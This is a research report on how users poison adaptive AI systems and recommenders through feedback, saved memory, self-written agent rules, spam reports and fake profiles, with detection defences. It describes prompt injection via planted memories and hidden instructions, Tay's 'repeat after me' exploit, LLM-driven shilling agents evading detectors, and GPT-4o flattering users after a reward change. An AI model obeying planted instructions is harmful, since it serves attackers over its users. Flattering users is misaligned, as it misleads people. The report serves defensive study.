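# User manipulation of AI systems that learn or remember: what counts as exploitation and how it could be detected

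## How AI systems change through use, and what users can reach

An adaptive AI system changes its behaviour based on what its users did earlier. Examples include a spam filter that learns from spam reports, a chatbot whose maker retrains it on ratings, and an assistant that keeps notes on the people it talks to. This adaptation is usually the point of the product, but it also lets ordinary users alter the system through the buttons and text boxes they already have, without breaking into anything. Some abuse this access with false ratings or planted notes, and their input can look much like everyone else's.

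AI systems change through use in three ways. In retraining, the operator (the company or group that runs the system) adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, according to how users responded. With saved memory, the system stores text and reads it again in a later session, while the weights stay the same. With self-written rules, an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor) draws lessons from its past work and applies them to new tasks. Users can influence some of the steps in these processes.

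| Step | Retraining | Saved memory | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Vote, reaction, another message † | Statement, request, shared file † | Task, correction, material the agent reads † |
| Logging | Operator stores the exchange and the signal | System keeps the conversation or document | System keeps a record of the whole task |
| Filtering | Operator samples and screens the data; wording and volume affect what gets through † | Model selects what to keep; wording affects the choice † | Model labels the task a success, a failure or a harm; the content affects the label † |
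| Update or write | Training changes the weights | System saves a text entry | Model writes a lesson or rule and saves it |
| Later effect | Everyone who uses the new model | The same user, or everyone who shares the store | Any later task that calls up the rule |

### Retraining on feedback signals

A feedback signal is anything a user does that the system treats as a judgement of its output. A thumbs-up is the obvious case, but many signals are less visible. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took the chat model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. Meta tried signals including emoji reactions, written comments and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. Users who kept chatting were probably unaware that this could count as feedback.

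Learning algorithms adjust a system to increase a number called the reward, which operators often compute from feedback signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them using a weighted mix of reward signals, then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

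Preference tuning is the general name for changing a language model's weights so that responses rated well become more likely. One common version, which Meta used, starts with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. It gives each response a score r, and it puts the chance that people prefer response A to response B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

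Suppose someone asks a chatbot what it thinks of a business plan. Response A praises the plan, and response B points out a hole in the budget. If people choose A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the reward model scores A about one point above B. Training the chatbot against that score makes it praise plans more often, including plans that nobody has rated. The method is useful because its effects spread to new questions, which also means that a small set of votes can affect conversations other than the ones in which users cast them.

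Other methods don't use the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single up or down votes. Both use the ratio of a response's probability under the new weights to its probability under a fixed reference copy. Training raises this ratio for liked responses and lowers it for disliked ones, at least relative to the liked ones.

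Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Hypnosis* that an ordinary user chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model always writes the response. A hostile user therefore has to get the model to produce the unwanted response before rewarding it.

Meta's pipeline put many more steps between users and the model's training. It logged millions of conversations, removed private and unsafe material, thinned out closely similar prompts, and capped each character's share of the sample at 3%. Paid annotators then ranked responses, and their rankings provided the main reward. Nie and colleagues gave user signals a secondary role because the signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of another message, to help select training examples. Meta designed the thinning and the cap for variety, not defence, but they would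 probably also reduce the influence of a user who sent the same thing a thousand times. Users also played a part in the last stage, when each candidate model typically received about a tenth of traffic for a week and Meta measured how much people engaged with it.

User votes can change a model that millions use even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Fully restoring the older model took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear from this episode how much the votes contributed on their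 own. Other products have a shorter loop between use and training, including the code editor Cursor, which retrains its Composer model on live user behaviour.

### Saved memory and how it comes back

Persistent memory is text that an assistant or agent saves from one session and reads in later ones. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists four sources of this text: an explicit request from the user, an automatic summary of a conversation, something the agent observed while working, and a memory passed on by another agent.

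ChatGPT uses several of these channels. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can save details on request or unprompted, and it may draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Other people write most of the email in an inbox, so text the user didn't write can shape an answer. Deleting the chat where a detail first came up does not necessarily delete the saved memory. The channels also connect, because OpenAI may use remembered information from personal accounts to train its models unless the user has turned that setting off.

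A store soon holds more than a model can usefully read at once, so the system has to select which notes to load. The usual method is retrieval by similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with related meanings, and the system fetches the notes whose lists are closest to that of the new question. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but a simplified example can use three, standing for food, travel and pets. The question "Which snacks should I pack for the train?" might get (0.8, 0.6, 0). A note that the user is allergic to peanuts gets (1, 0, 0), a note about a commute to Leeds gets (0, 1, 0), and a note with the dog's name gets (0, 0, 1). Multiplying each note's numbers by the question's, position by position, and adding the results gives similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. If the system loads the best two notes, it adds the allergy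 and commute notes to the model's input and leaves out the note with the dog's name.

That sum does not measure whether a note is true. A false note saying that the user has outgrown the peanut allergy would score about as high as the true one, and the model would read both.

Some systems load stored notes without first matching them to the user's question. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, keeps an index of its own notes and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first, at the start of every conversation. An entry near the top of the index can therefore affect a conversation whatever the user asks. The files are plain text on the user's machine, and the user can read and edit them.

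Shared memory is persistent memory that many users add to and that the system reads when answering any of them. GitHub (2026) built a shared memory for Copilot, its coding assistant. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a code change finds that a version number has to match in three places. It saves that fact, a reason for remembering it, and citations to the three lines of code. Another developer who later changes one of those lines gets a reminder about the other two. Only activity by people with write access to a repository can create these entries, but everyone with access to the repository's memory receives them. GitHub deletes entries that go unused for 28 days.

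Copilot checks the cited code before relying on a stored fact. GitHub tested this check by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. It reports that the agents caught and corrected them in every test case. This is good evidence that the check works on falsehoods the code can refute. It is less relevant to a note such as "the team prefers this library", because there may be no code to check it against. GitHub says only that the system uses its best judgement for personal preferences, which Copilot stores separately for each user.

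### Rules and lessons that an agent writes for itself

Some systems go beyond saving notes and turn experience into guidance for their own later work. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a stored record as self-evolution only if it is part of a cycle in which experience updates a reusable component and later runs draw on that component. In practice, this is hard to separate from saved memory. Claude Code's notes, for example, include corrections that a user gave and approaches that the user confirmed, which fall between records and rules.

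*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of the full cycle. After an agent finishes a task, a language model labels the attempt a success or a failure without an answer key. A model then distils the attempt into lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the reasoning behind it. The system stores these lessons, finds the ones relevant to the next task by similarity, and adds them to the agent's instructions. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, this raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% without memory to 48.8%. But the system stores lessons based on mistaken labels in the same way as sound ones.

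The rules an agent learns often rest on a single episode. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that 147 task records produced 290 short lessons, and that merging near-duplicates left 191 guidelines, 144 of which rested on one lesson each. The system records how many lessons support each guideline, so an operator could withhold those with little support, but this would discard most of what the agent learned.

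Users can have a large but indirect influence on the rules a system learns. The user supplies the task, the corrections and sometimes the documents, and the model writes the rule. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) describes an attack on a security system that learns rules from attacks on the agent it protects. The agent read material containing a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and it complied. The security system correctly labelled the episode harmful, but then wrote a rule broad enough to block legitimate invitations too. The attacker caused this without ever writing to the rule store. The attack works only if the agent first follows the hidden instruction, and several current models did not.

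### Poisoning compared with an ordinary prompt

Poisoning means putting false or misleading material into what a system learns from or remembers, in order to change its later behaviour. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example involving retraining, in which an AI travel agent learns from ratings and automated accounts give it five stars whenever it picks a certain overpriced provider and one star when it picks an honest one. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) formally defines a memory attack as a payload, the channel that carries it and a target instruction. The attack succeeds if the memory store afterwards contains that instruction or a paraphrase of it, but it does harm only if the entry later comes up and changes an answer. The injection success rate is the share of attempts that get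 material into the store, and the attack success rate is the share of later test queries on which the system behaves as the attacker wanted.

A manipulative prompt typically stops working when the conversation ends. David Kasabji, a threat-intelligence specialist interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), contrasts this with a planted fact that an assistant recalls weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

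The delay between a manipulation and its effect makes the cause hard to find. Lin and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which an agent reads a doctored web page, saves a summary of it, and weeks later retrieves the summary during a different task and calls the wrong tool. A detector that inspects one exchange at a time can't connect the harmless-looking save to the puzzling action. Harmful material can also be difficult to remove. In a study that Lin and colleagues describe, an agent had built new skills on top of harmful ones. Deleting the originals recovered little of the lost performance, and deleting everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

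When users share a memory store or a retrained model, one user's input can also affect other users. *PerMIT* (2026) notes that this can happen in shared memory without an attacker, when one person's harmless entry misleads the system about another person.

Tracing any of this requires provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and through which channel it arrived. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes storing with each memory its source, a trust level, the history of its rewriting and whether it derives from outside material. But many agents save summaries, which can omit the source. A stranger's web page claiming that peanut allergies fade with age could become a note that the user's allergy has probably passed, with no sign that a stranger wrote the original. Summaries can also state a claim more confidently than the user did, as sometimes happened in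 tests cited by Lin and colleagues. ChatGPT now lists sources under some personalised answers, but OpenAI warns that the list may leave out factors that shaped the response. Provenance also can't establish that an entry is true, because a user who is authorised to write to a memory can still write something false.

### A provisional definition of exploitation

Most influence on adaptive systems is welcome. A developer who tells a coding agent to stop using a certain package manager is deliberately changing its later behaviour, which is what the operator built the memory for. Exploitation should therefore mean only the deliberate use of a system's learning or memory to produce behaviour that the operator or other users would not accept.

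The word "deliberate" excludes the GPT-4o update, where people were voting for answers they liked. It also excludes a fault that Noor and Jiang found in the same security system, which sometimes labelled legitimate actions harmful and wrote restrictive rules when there was no attacker. The word "channel" excludes a prompt that misleads a chatbot for one conversation and has no lasting effect. The last clause is the least settled, since an operator may object to something many users want, such as an organised campaign of honest downvotes, and users may object to something the operator allows. This report presents the cases first and then tests the definition against them.

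## Chatbots that learned from hostile conversations: Tay and BlenderBot 3

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and took it down within a day because it was posting racist abuse. The public record doesn't show how much of the abuse Tay had learned from users, though people often cite it as the classic case of users poisoning an AI system. There is much better evidence about Meta's BlenderBot 3, released in 2022. Its makers expected hostile users, published many of the conversations and tested ways of learning from the users who weren't hostile.

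### What happened to Tay

Tay had the persona of a flippant 19-year-old. Microsoft said on the bot's website, quoted in Snopes's *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), that it had built Tay from anonymised public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. It also told visitors that Tay got smarter the more they chatted with it. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets and gained over 50,000 followers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). It ran for about 16 hours, so it averaged roughly 100 tweets a minute, far too many for staff to review before they were posted.

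Users soon found that Tay would copy them. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one who failed to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay, then typed "repeat after me" and succeeded. Others sent in pictures of Hitler for a game in which Tay circled a face in a photo and captioned it. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and more people joined in.

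Microsoft explained the episode in three different ways within about two days. It first said that "as it learns", Tay gave some inappropriate responses that reflected how people were talking to it. In a second statement, reported by DW, it blamed a coordinated effort by some users "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), published on 25 March, Microsoft apologised and said that a coordinated attack by a subset of people had exploited a vulnerability, but didn't say what the vulnerability was. The first explanation implies that Tay had learned the abuse from users. The other two are equally consistent with users simply having found a command that made the bot say whatever they typed.

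Dictation certainly accounts for many of Tay's offensive tweets. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) traced many of the nastiest to users telling Tay to "repeat after me". A security blogger went further in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), arguing that dictation explained almost every offensive tweet and that learning played no part. The blogger reported analysing tens of thousands of tweets but posted only a small, non-random sample. The post also relies on a claim, unconfirmed by Microsoft, that Tay ran on an old library of scripted chatbot rules.

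Some offensive replies had no such prompt. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". A reporter for MIT Technology Review got a crude reply about Taylor Swift and rape after doing little to provoke it. These examples show that Tay could be offensive without being told what to say, but not where it got the material. The material may have come from the public data Microsoft used before launch. Tay may also have stored users' phrases and reused them, as TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it* suggested, or it may have retrained on the conversations. Within 15 hours Tay called feminism a cancer and also said that it loved feminism, which gives reason to doubt that users had steadily taught it one view. Asking the same questions of a copy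 saved before launch and of the version Microsoft switched off could test these explanations, but Microsoft's apology included no such comparison.

Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had learned. Later accounts mostly omit this uncertainty. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces an entry from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, states as fact that "repeat after me" skewed Tay's dataset and led it to abuse innocent users unprompted. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) lists Tay as a real-world case of data poisoning. By the provisional definition in the previous section, a user who made Tay repeat a slur abused the bot without exploiting its learning, because the same command would have worked on a bot that never learned anything.

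Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on about a week later. Tay spammed its followers, and Microsoft shut it down again. That December, Microsoft released a different chatbot, Zo. One expert advised at the time that developers block words such as "genocide" and stop the bot from repeating comments. Those measures would have prevented many of the tweets, but they wouldn't protect a system that stores conversations and trains on them later, which is what Meta set out to build.

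### How Meta planned to learn from the public

BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could like or dislike each message, and a dislike opened a menu of reasons. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that the model's weights didn't change during conversations. Meta planned to retrain it on large batches of data, which left time to screen the data. It also meant a hostile user couldn't see within minutes whether a trick had worked.

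Meta would need to screen many of the messages people sent to BlenderBot 3. In early conversations, crowdworkers, whom Meta paid to do small online tasks, judged 31% of users' messages to be bad, and 42% of the bad messages to be rude or inappropriate. Users who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more, so a person's record could help Meta judge their next message.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues tested this idea with a benchmark called SafetyMix. The task was to train a classifier to sort messages into safe and unsafe, using data from a mixture of honest "helpers" and "trolls". The messages came from crowdworkers, but the trolls were simulated. Each simulated user supplied about ten labelled messages, and the training set had only 200. In the main test, half the data came from trolls who gave the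 wrong label 80% of the time. Ju and colleagues measured errors on 1,000 clean messages, weighting the safe and unsafe groups equally so that random guessing would be wrong half the time.

For their main filters, they train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels of the rest, and compare those predictions with the labels users gave. One filter drops each message whose two labels differ. Another drops everything from a user whose labels differ from the predictions too often. A third removes the worst users first, then the mismatched messages from those who remain.

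A fourth filter, the soft user score, gives each message

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g.

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over that user's other messages, and α sets the weight of the single message. Suppose α is 0.5, the filter drops anything that scores below 0.5, and two users each submit a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.4. The filter keeps the first user's label, which scores 0.65 because that user's other labels average 0.9, and drops the second user's, which scores 0.3 because the others average 0.2.

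The table shows the classifier's error rates in three of the settings that Ju and colleagues tested.

| Filter | Helpers only | Half trolls, 80% of their labels wrong | Half trolls, subtle abuse marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop disputed messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft user score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
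| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing all of a user's messages worked less well against ordinary trolls than removing individual messages, probably because even trolls supplied some correct labels and the dataset was small. Combining the two methods worked best. The combined filter found 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of what it removed was troll material.

A user's record helps distinguish trolls from honest users. Suppose the checking model is right about 80% of messages and its mistakes are independent. It will dispute 20% of an honest user's labels and 68% of a troll's. Dropping every disputed label would lose a fifth of the honest data. Excluding only users with at least six disputed labels out of ten would remove about 81% of the trolls and fewer than 1% of the honest users.

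The approach failed in the last setting in the table, where trolls wrote abuse without obvious slurs and always marked it safe. Checking single messages found only 12% of their material. Dropping suspicious users found 63% and removed nobody else's, but the resulting classifier made more errors than one trained with no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was the lack of any correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse, which removing mislabelled ones could not provide.

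They also tested the soft score on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations, and it identified low-quality messages better than checking each message on its own. This supports the idea that rude users are repeat offenders. The test scored what people wrote and involved no votes, so it provides little evidence about dishonest voting.

### Patient trolls and honest dissenters

A troll can weaken these filters by behaving well most of the time. In the calculation above, someone who lies about one label in five has a 6% chance of being excluded. Such a user does less damage per message, but the tactic suits an attacker who wants to change the system's behaviour on one narrow subject.

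A user who behaves well at first and turns hostile later is a harder case, and SafetyMix has no troll who does this. The soft score suggests how such a user would fare. Suppose a user submits 90 honest labels, each given a probability of 0.9 by the model, and then ten false ones, each given 0.2. Each false label would score about 0.52, just enough to be kept under the settings used earlier, while the same ten labels from a new account would score 0.2. An operator could give recent messages more weight, but honest users' good records would then protect them less.

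The filters can also exclude honest people who disagree with the majority, because they measure disagreement with a model trained on everyone's labels, not motives. If half of someone's labels differ from the model's because their community uses certain words differently, the six-in-ten rule excludes them about 38% of the time, the same rate as for a troll who lies about half of their labels. SafetyMix can't measure this harm, because every helper in it gives the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. It also includes a "lazy troll" who labels carelessly but without hostile intent.

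Shuster and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with 70% of real users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. They counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, and this strict rule may explain some of the disputed likes. They did not establish whether hostile users caused the remaining disagreement.

### What the conversations were worth

In Meta's follow-up study, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and some 60,000 met that definition. Many users in those conversations still seemed to give honest feedback. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the bot messages that these users had liked, compared with 92% in ordinary conversations. A filter that discarded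 everything from abusive users would therefore have removed a lot of usable feedback.

Xu and colleagues applied a user-level filter to the votes before training a reward model to tell good responses from bad. The filter raised the model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker judgements instead of the 94,000 user votes gave 88.8%. This comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers, since crowdworkers also supplied the test answers, but the filter clearly closed only a small part of the gap. Combining both sources gave 89.2%.

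The worst-performing method was training the chatbot to imitate users directly. When Xu and colleagues did this with a smaller version, the share of its responses that the reward model rated good fell from about 83% to 79%. When they instead used the reward model to sort the bot's own past messages, then trained it towards the good ones and away from the bad, the share rose to 90%. Human evaluators rated 94.4% of responses from the full-size successor, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

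Meta made public chats useful by paying people to judge them before the model learned from them. It did the same in its later pipeline for AI characters.

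## False reports and fake accounts against spam filters and recommender systems

Meta could pay people to check its chatbot's feedback, but spam filters receive far more mail than anyone could pay reviewers to read, so they mostly have to rely on their users' reports. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who supplies 1% of the mail a filter learns from can make it useless, even if every user reports spam honestly.

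### Poisoning SpamBayes with real spam

SpamBayes was an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. It gives each word a spam score between 0 and 1, combines the scores of a message's most telling words, and sorts the message into spam, legitimate or unsure. Leaving aside a small correction for rare words, a word's score is

score = s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam in the training mail that contains the word, and h is the share of legitimate mail that contains it.

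Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains its spam filter regularly, for example every week, on everyone's mail. The attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. Recipients correctly mark them as spam, and the next retraining raises the spam score of every word in them. Legitimate mail that uses those words then starts to look like spam to the filter.

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the attacker adds 101 more spam messages that contain both of the following words. A common word that appears in 50 of the original spam messages and 200 legitimate ones rises from a score of 0.20 to 0.43. A rare word that appears in two of the original spam messages and ten legitimate ones rises from 0.17 to 0.91. Most words are rare, so a few attack messages can change the scores of a large part of the vocabulary.

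Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on real email. The most damaging practical version used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages were very long. At 2% of the mail, the attack messages in the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages combined. Limiting how many words the filter learns from each message would probably have helped, although an attacker could respond with shorter messages and a better-chosen word list.

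This is an availability failure, meaning the system stops doing its legitimate work. A spammer can profit if users turn the filter off. Another version of the attack hides one message. For example, a contractor could send a company spam full of a rival's product and staff names, so that the rival's bid ends up in the spam folder. When the simulated attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

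The troll filters in the previous section would be little use here. They look for labels that seem wrong, and these labels are right.

### Reject On Negative Impact

The main defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed, Reject On Negative Impact, measures what a message does to the filter. It takes no account of who sent the message. For each candidate message, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages at random from the existing pool, and another 50 for validation.
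2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and a second filter on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on the 50 validation messages and count how many more mistakes the second one makes.
4. Do this five times with fresh draws and average the results.
5. Leave the candidate out of training if the average damage is too large.

Suppose that adding a candidate makes the filter correctly classify 7, 6, 8, 7 and 6 fewer legitimate messages in the five rounds, an average loss of 6.8. In the experiment, every dictionary message caused an average loss of at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4. Any threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 catches all the attack messages and none of the 120 ordinary ones.

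The result is promising, but the test was small. Even with no false alarms among 120 messages, the true false positive rate could still be around 2.5%, which would mean losing 125 messages out of 5,000. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 also comes from filters trained on only 20 messages, where adding a single message has a large effect. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and planned larger ones.

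The defence failed against the attack on a single target message. Training on the attack messages did no more visible damage than training on ordinary spam, because the target message hadn't arrived yet and so wasn't in the validation set. Because the defence tests candidates one at a time, it could also miss a thousand messages that each do too little harm to cross the threshold but do a lot of harm together.

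Nelson and colleagues also tried moving the cut-offs between spam, unsure and legitimate mail to match the distorted scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam category, but the filter then labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail.

### False reports to Gmail

Attackers can also submit false labels. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on anti-abuse work at Google, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them made the filter worse, so his account is good evidence that spammers thought the method worth trying, but not that it worked.

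One recommended defence is to limit how much any one user or internet address can contribute to the training data, for example by giving less weight to each additional report. If a user's first report counts in full, the second as a half, the third as a third, and so on, a thousand reports from one account have the weight of about 7.5 single reports. But a thousand accounts that each send one report still have a weight of 1,000. The limit therefore gives attackers a reason to acquire fake accounts, and Bursztein considers such limits a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses.

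Bursztein also recommends comparing each newly trained filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and launching the new one only if it correctly classifies a curated set of attacks and normal messages. These checks test the whole retrained filter, so they can catch the combined damage from many small reports that Reject On Negative Impact might accept individually. The curated set can't reveal errors on kinds of mail it doesn't contain.

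Users can turn feedback against legitimate content too. In 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores. Bursztein advises operators not to let reports trigger penalties directly, and not to assume that whoever benefits from fake praise is responsible for it. Attackers sometimes buy fake likes for innocent people's content to cover their tracks or to get those people punished.

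### How fake profiles raise or sink an item

Lam and Riedl warned in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004) that producers might lie to recommender systems to get their products recommended more often than their competitors'. The same motive can lead people to rig votes on chatbot rankings and plant promotional entries in assistants' memory.

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. In the simplified example below, the system predicts Ana's rating of a film she hasn't seen.

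| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Target film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Fake account 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 or 1 |
| Fake account 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 or 1 |

The system adds up the differences between Ana's ratings and another user's ratings of films A, B and C. If the total is d, that user's rating of the target film gets a weight of 1 / (1 + d). Ben and Cara each differ from Ana by one point, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Dev differs by ten points and gets a weight of 0.09. Without the fake accounts, the weighted average of the three ratings of the target film is 3.0.

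The fake accounts imitate Ana's tastes and get weights of 1 and 0.5. If both give the target film five stars, which researchers call a push attack, Ana's predicted rating rises to 4.2. If both give it one star, which they call a nuke attack, the prediction falls to 1.8. The fake accounts get their influence from their ratings of the other films, known as filler. If the two accounts had copied Dev's tastes instead, their five-star ratings would have raised Ana's prediction only to 3.3.

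An attacker usually can't see real users' ratings and has to guess how to imitate them. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several standard shortcuts. A random attack rates filler items around the average for the whole system, while an average attack rates each one around that item's own average. A bandwagon attack adds top ratings for very popular items, which gives the fake accounts something in common with many real users.

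### What gives fake profiles away

The oldest detection methods look for ratings far from the average. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *TH-GNN*, trace them back about two decades, along with checks on how many items a user has rated and how much of the profile is filler. An attacker can easily fool a method that simply averages a user's deviations. Suppose an honest user rates 20 films with 500 ratings each and typically differs from the average by 0.8 stars. A fake account rates 19 such films within 0.1 stars of their averages, then gives five stars to an obscure film that averages 2.4 stars from ten ratings. The fake account's average deviation is less than a quarter of a star, so it looks more conventional than the honest user.

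One refinement divides each deviation by the number of ratings the film has. The fake account now scores 0.013 and the honest user 0.0016, because an unusual rating of an obscure film counts for much more. An attacker can lower the score by giving four stars instead of five, adding more filler, or promoting a better-known item. A large enough group of fake accounts also pulls the film's average towards its own rating, which makes each account look less extreme. An honest fan of an obscure film that most raters disliked would get a high score for the same reason as the fake account.

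Comparing profiles with each other is a better way to catch a group of fake accounts, because attackers who create accounts from one template tend to reuse the same filler items and ratings. Clustering can find users whose ratings are suspiciously alike. Principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces a large table of ratings to a few underlying patterns, can help separate mass-produced profiles from the more varied profiles of real people.

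Attackers adapt by varying the filler or by training a model to imitate real profiles. Many recommenders also use side features, which are data beyond the ratings. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) extends a profile generator to account for these. Imitating real profiles usually requires data about real users, which an outsider may not have.

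Timing is the third main signal. Someone promoting a product may create many accounts and post ratings from them within a short period. Swarup and colleagues built a detector that uses the time between a user's reviews, the text of those reviews, and the network of users and items. They found that its performance fell most when they removed the timing information. However, their detection scores are inconsistent with their false-alarm rates, so this is weak evidence that timing matters more than the other signals.

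An attacker can avoid a burst by spreading the ratings over several weeks. That delays the benefit and gives the operator longer to find the accounts. Operators also have to allow for bursts of honest ratings, such as those that arrive when a film comes out.

### Fake users written by language models

Language models make it easier to create fake profiles that are varied but coherent. In Gu and colleagues' attack, a model infers what sort of person would like the target item and generates varied personas. Each fake user then chooses and rates other items to fit its persona. It can also post reviews of those items, mentioning features they share with the target, so that a recommender that uses review text may connect the two.

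Gu and colleagues tested a language-model attack on three Amazon datasets, adding fake users equal to 5% of the real user base to promote randomly chosen items. In one rating-based book recommender, a target item appeared in the top ten about 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a random attack. An older attack that used popular items and extreme ratings did equally well in that test, but the language-model attack was more consistent across systems. It had much less effect on recommenders that also used reviews, where the books it promoted reached the top ten about 1% of the time or less.

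Users with little history were more likely than others to receive the promoted item, probably because the recommender knew less about their tastes. Two existing detectors did worse against these fake users than against any of the older attacks in the comparison.

Other experiments suggest that similarity can still reveal fake users when they don't coordinate. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors against several attacks on film ratings. One attack used a separate language-model agent to write each fake profile. An established PCA detector caught 78% of these profiles, and 94% of the accounts it flagged were fake. The other four detectors did slightly better overall. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the agents left repeated patterns because they followed a shared recipe.

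The same PCA detector did far worse when the fake users worked as a group. A coordinating agent tracks the campaign's success, changes what each account does, and rests accounts that start to look suspicious. The detector caught only 30% of the fake users, and most of the accounts it flagged were honest. The other four detectors did about as badly. In these tests, the attack hid most of its fake users and still promoted unpopular items more effectively than its rivals.

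The coordinator needs feedback from the recommender to tell whether the target is moving up the lists shown to its own accounts and whether the system seems to be ignoring those accounts' ratings. Bursztein's advice to give attackers as little feedback as possible, and to delay it, might therefore help here. Nguyen and colleagues ran their attack on public datasets, where they could measure its progress after every round.

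Recommenders built on language models can be vulnerable to very small amounts of false data. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied systems that turn each product into a short code and generate the code of the next product a customer might want, much as a language model generates the next word. Their attack adds fake shopping histories in which an obscure target product follows a popular one. After retraining, the system tends to recommend the target to real customers who have just looked at or bought the popular product.

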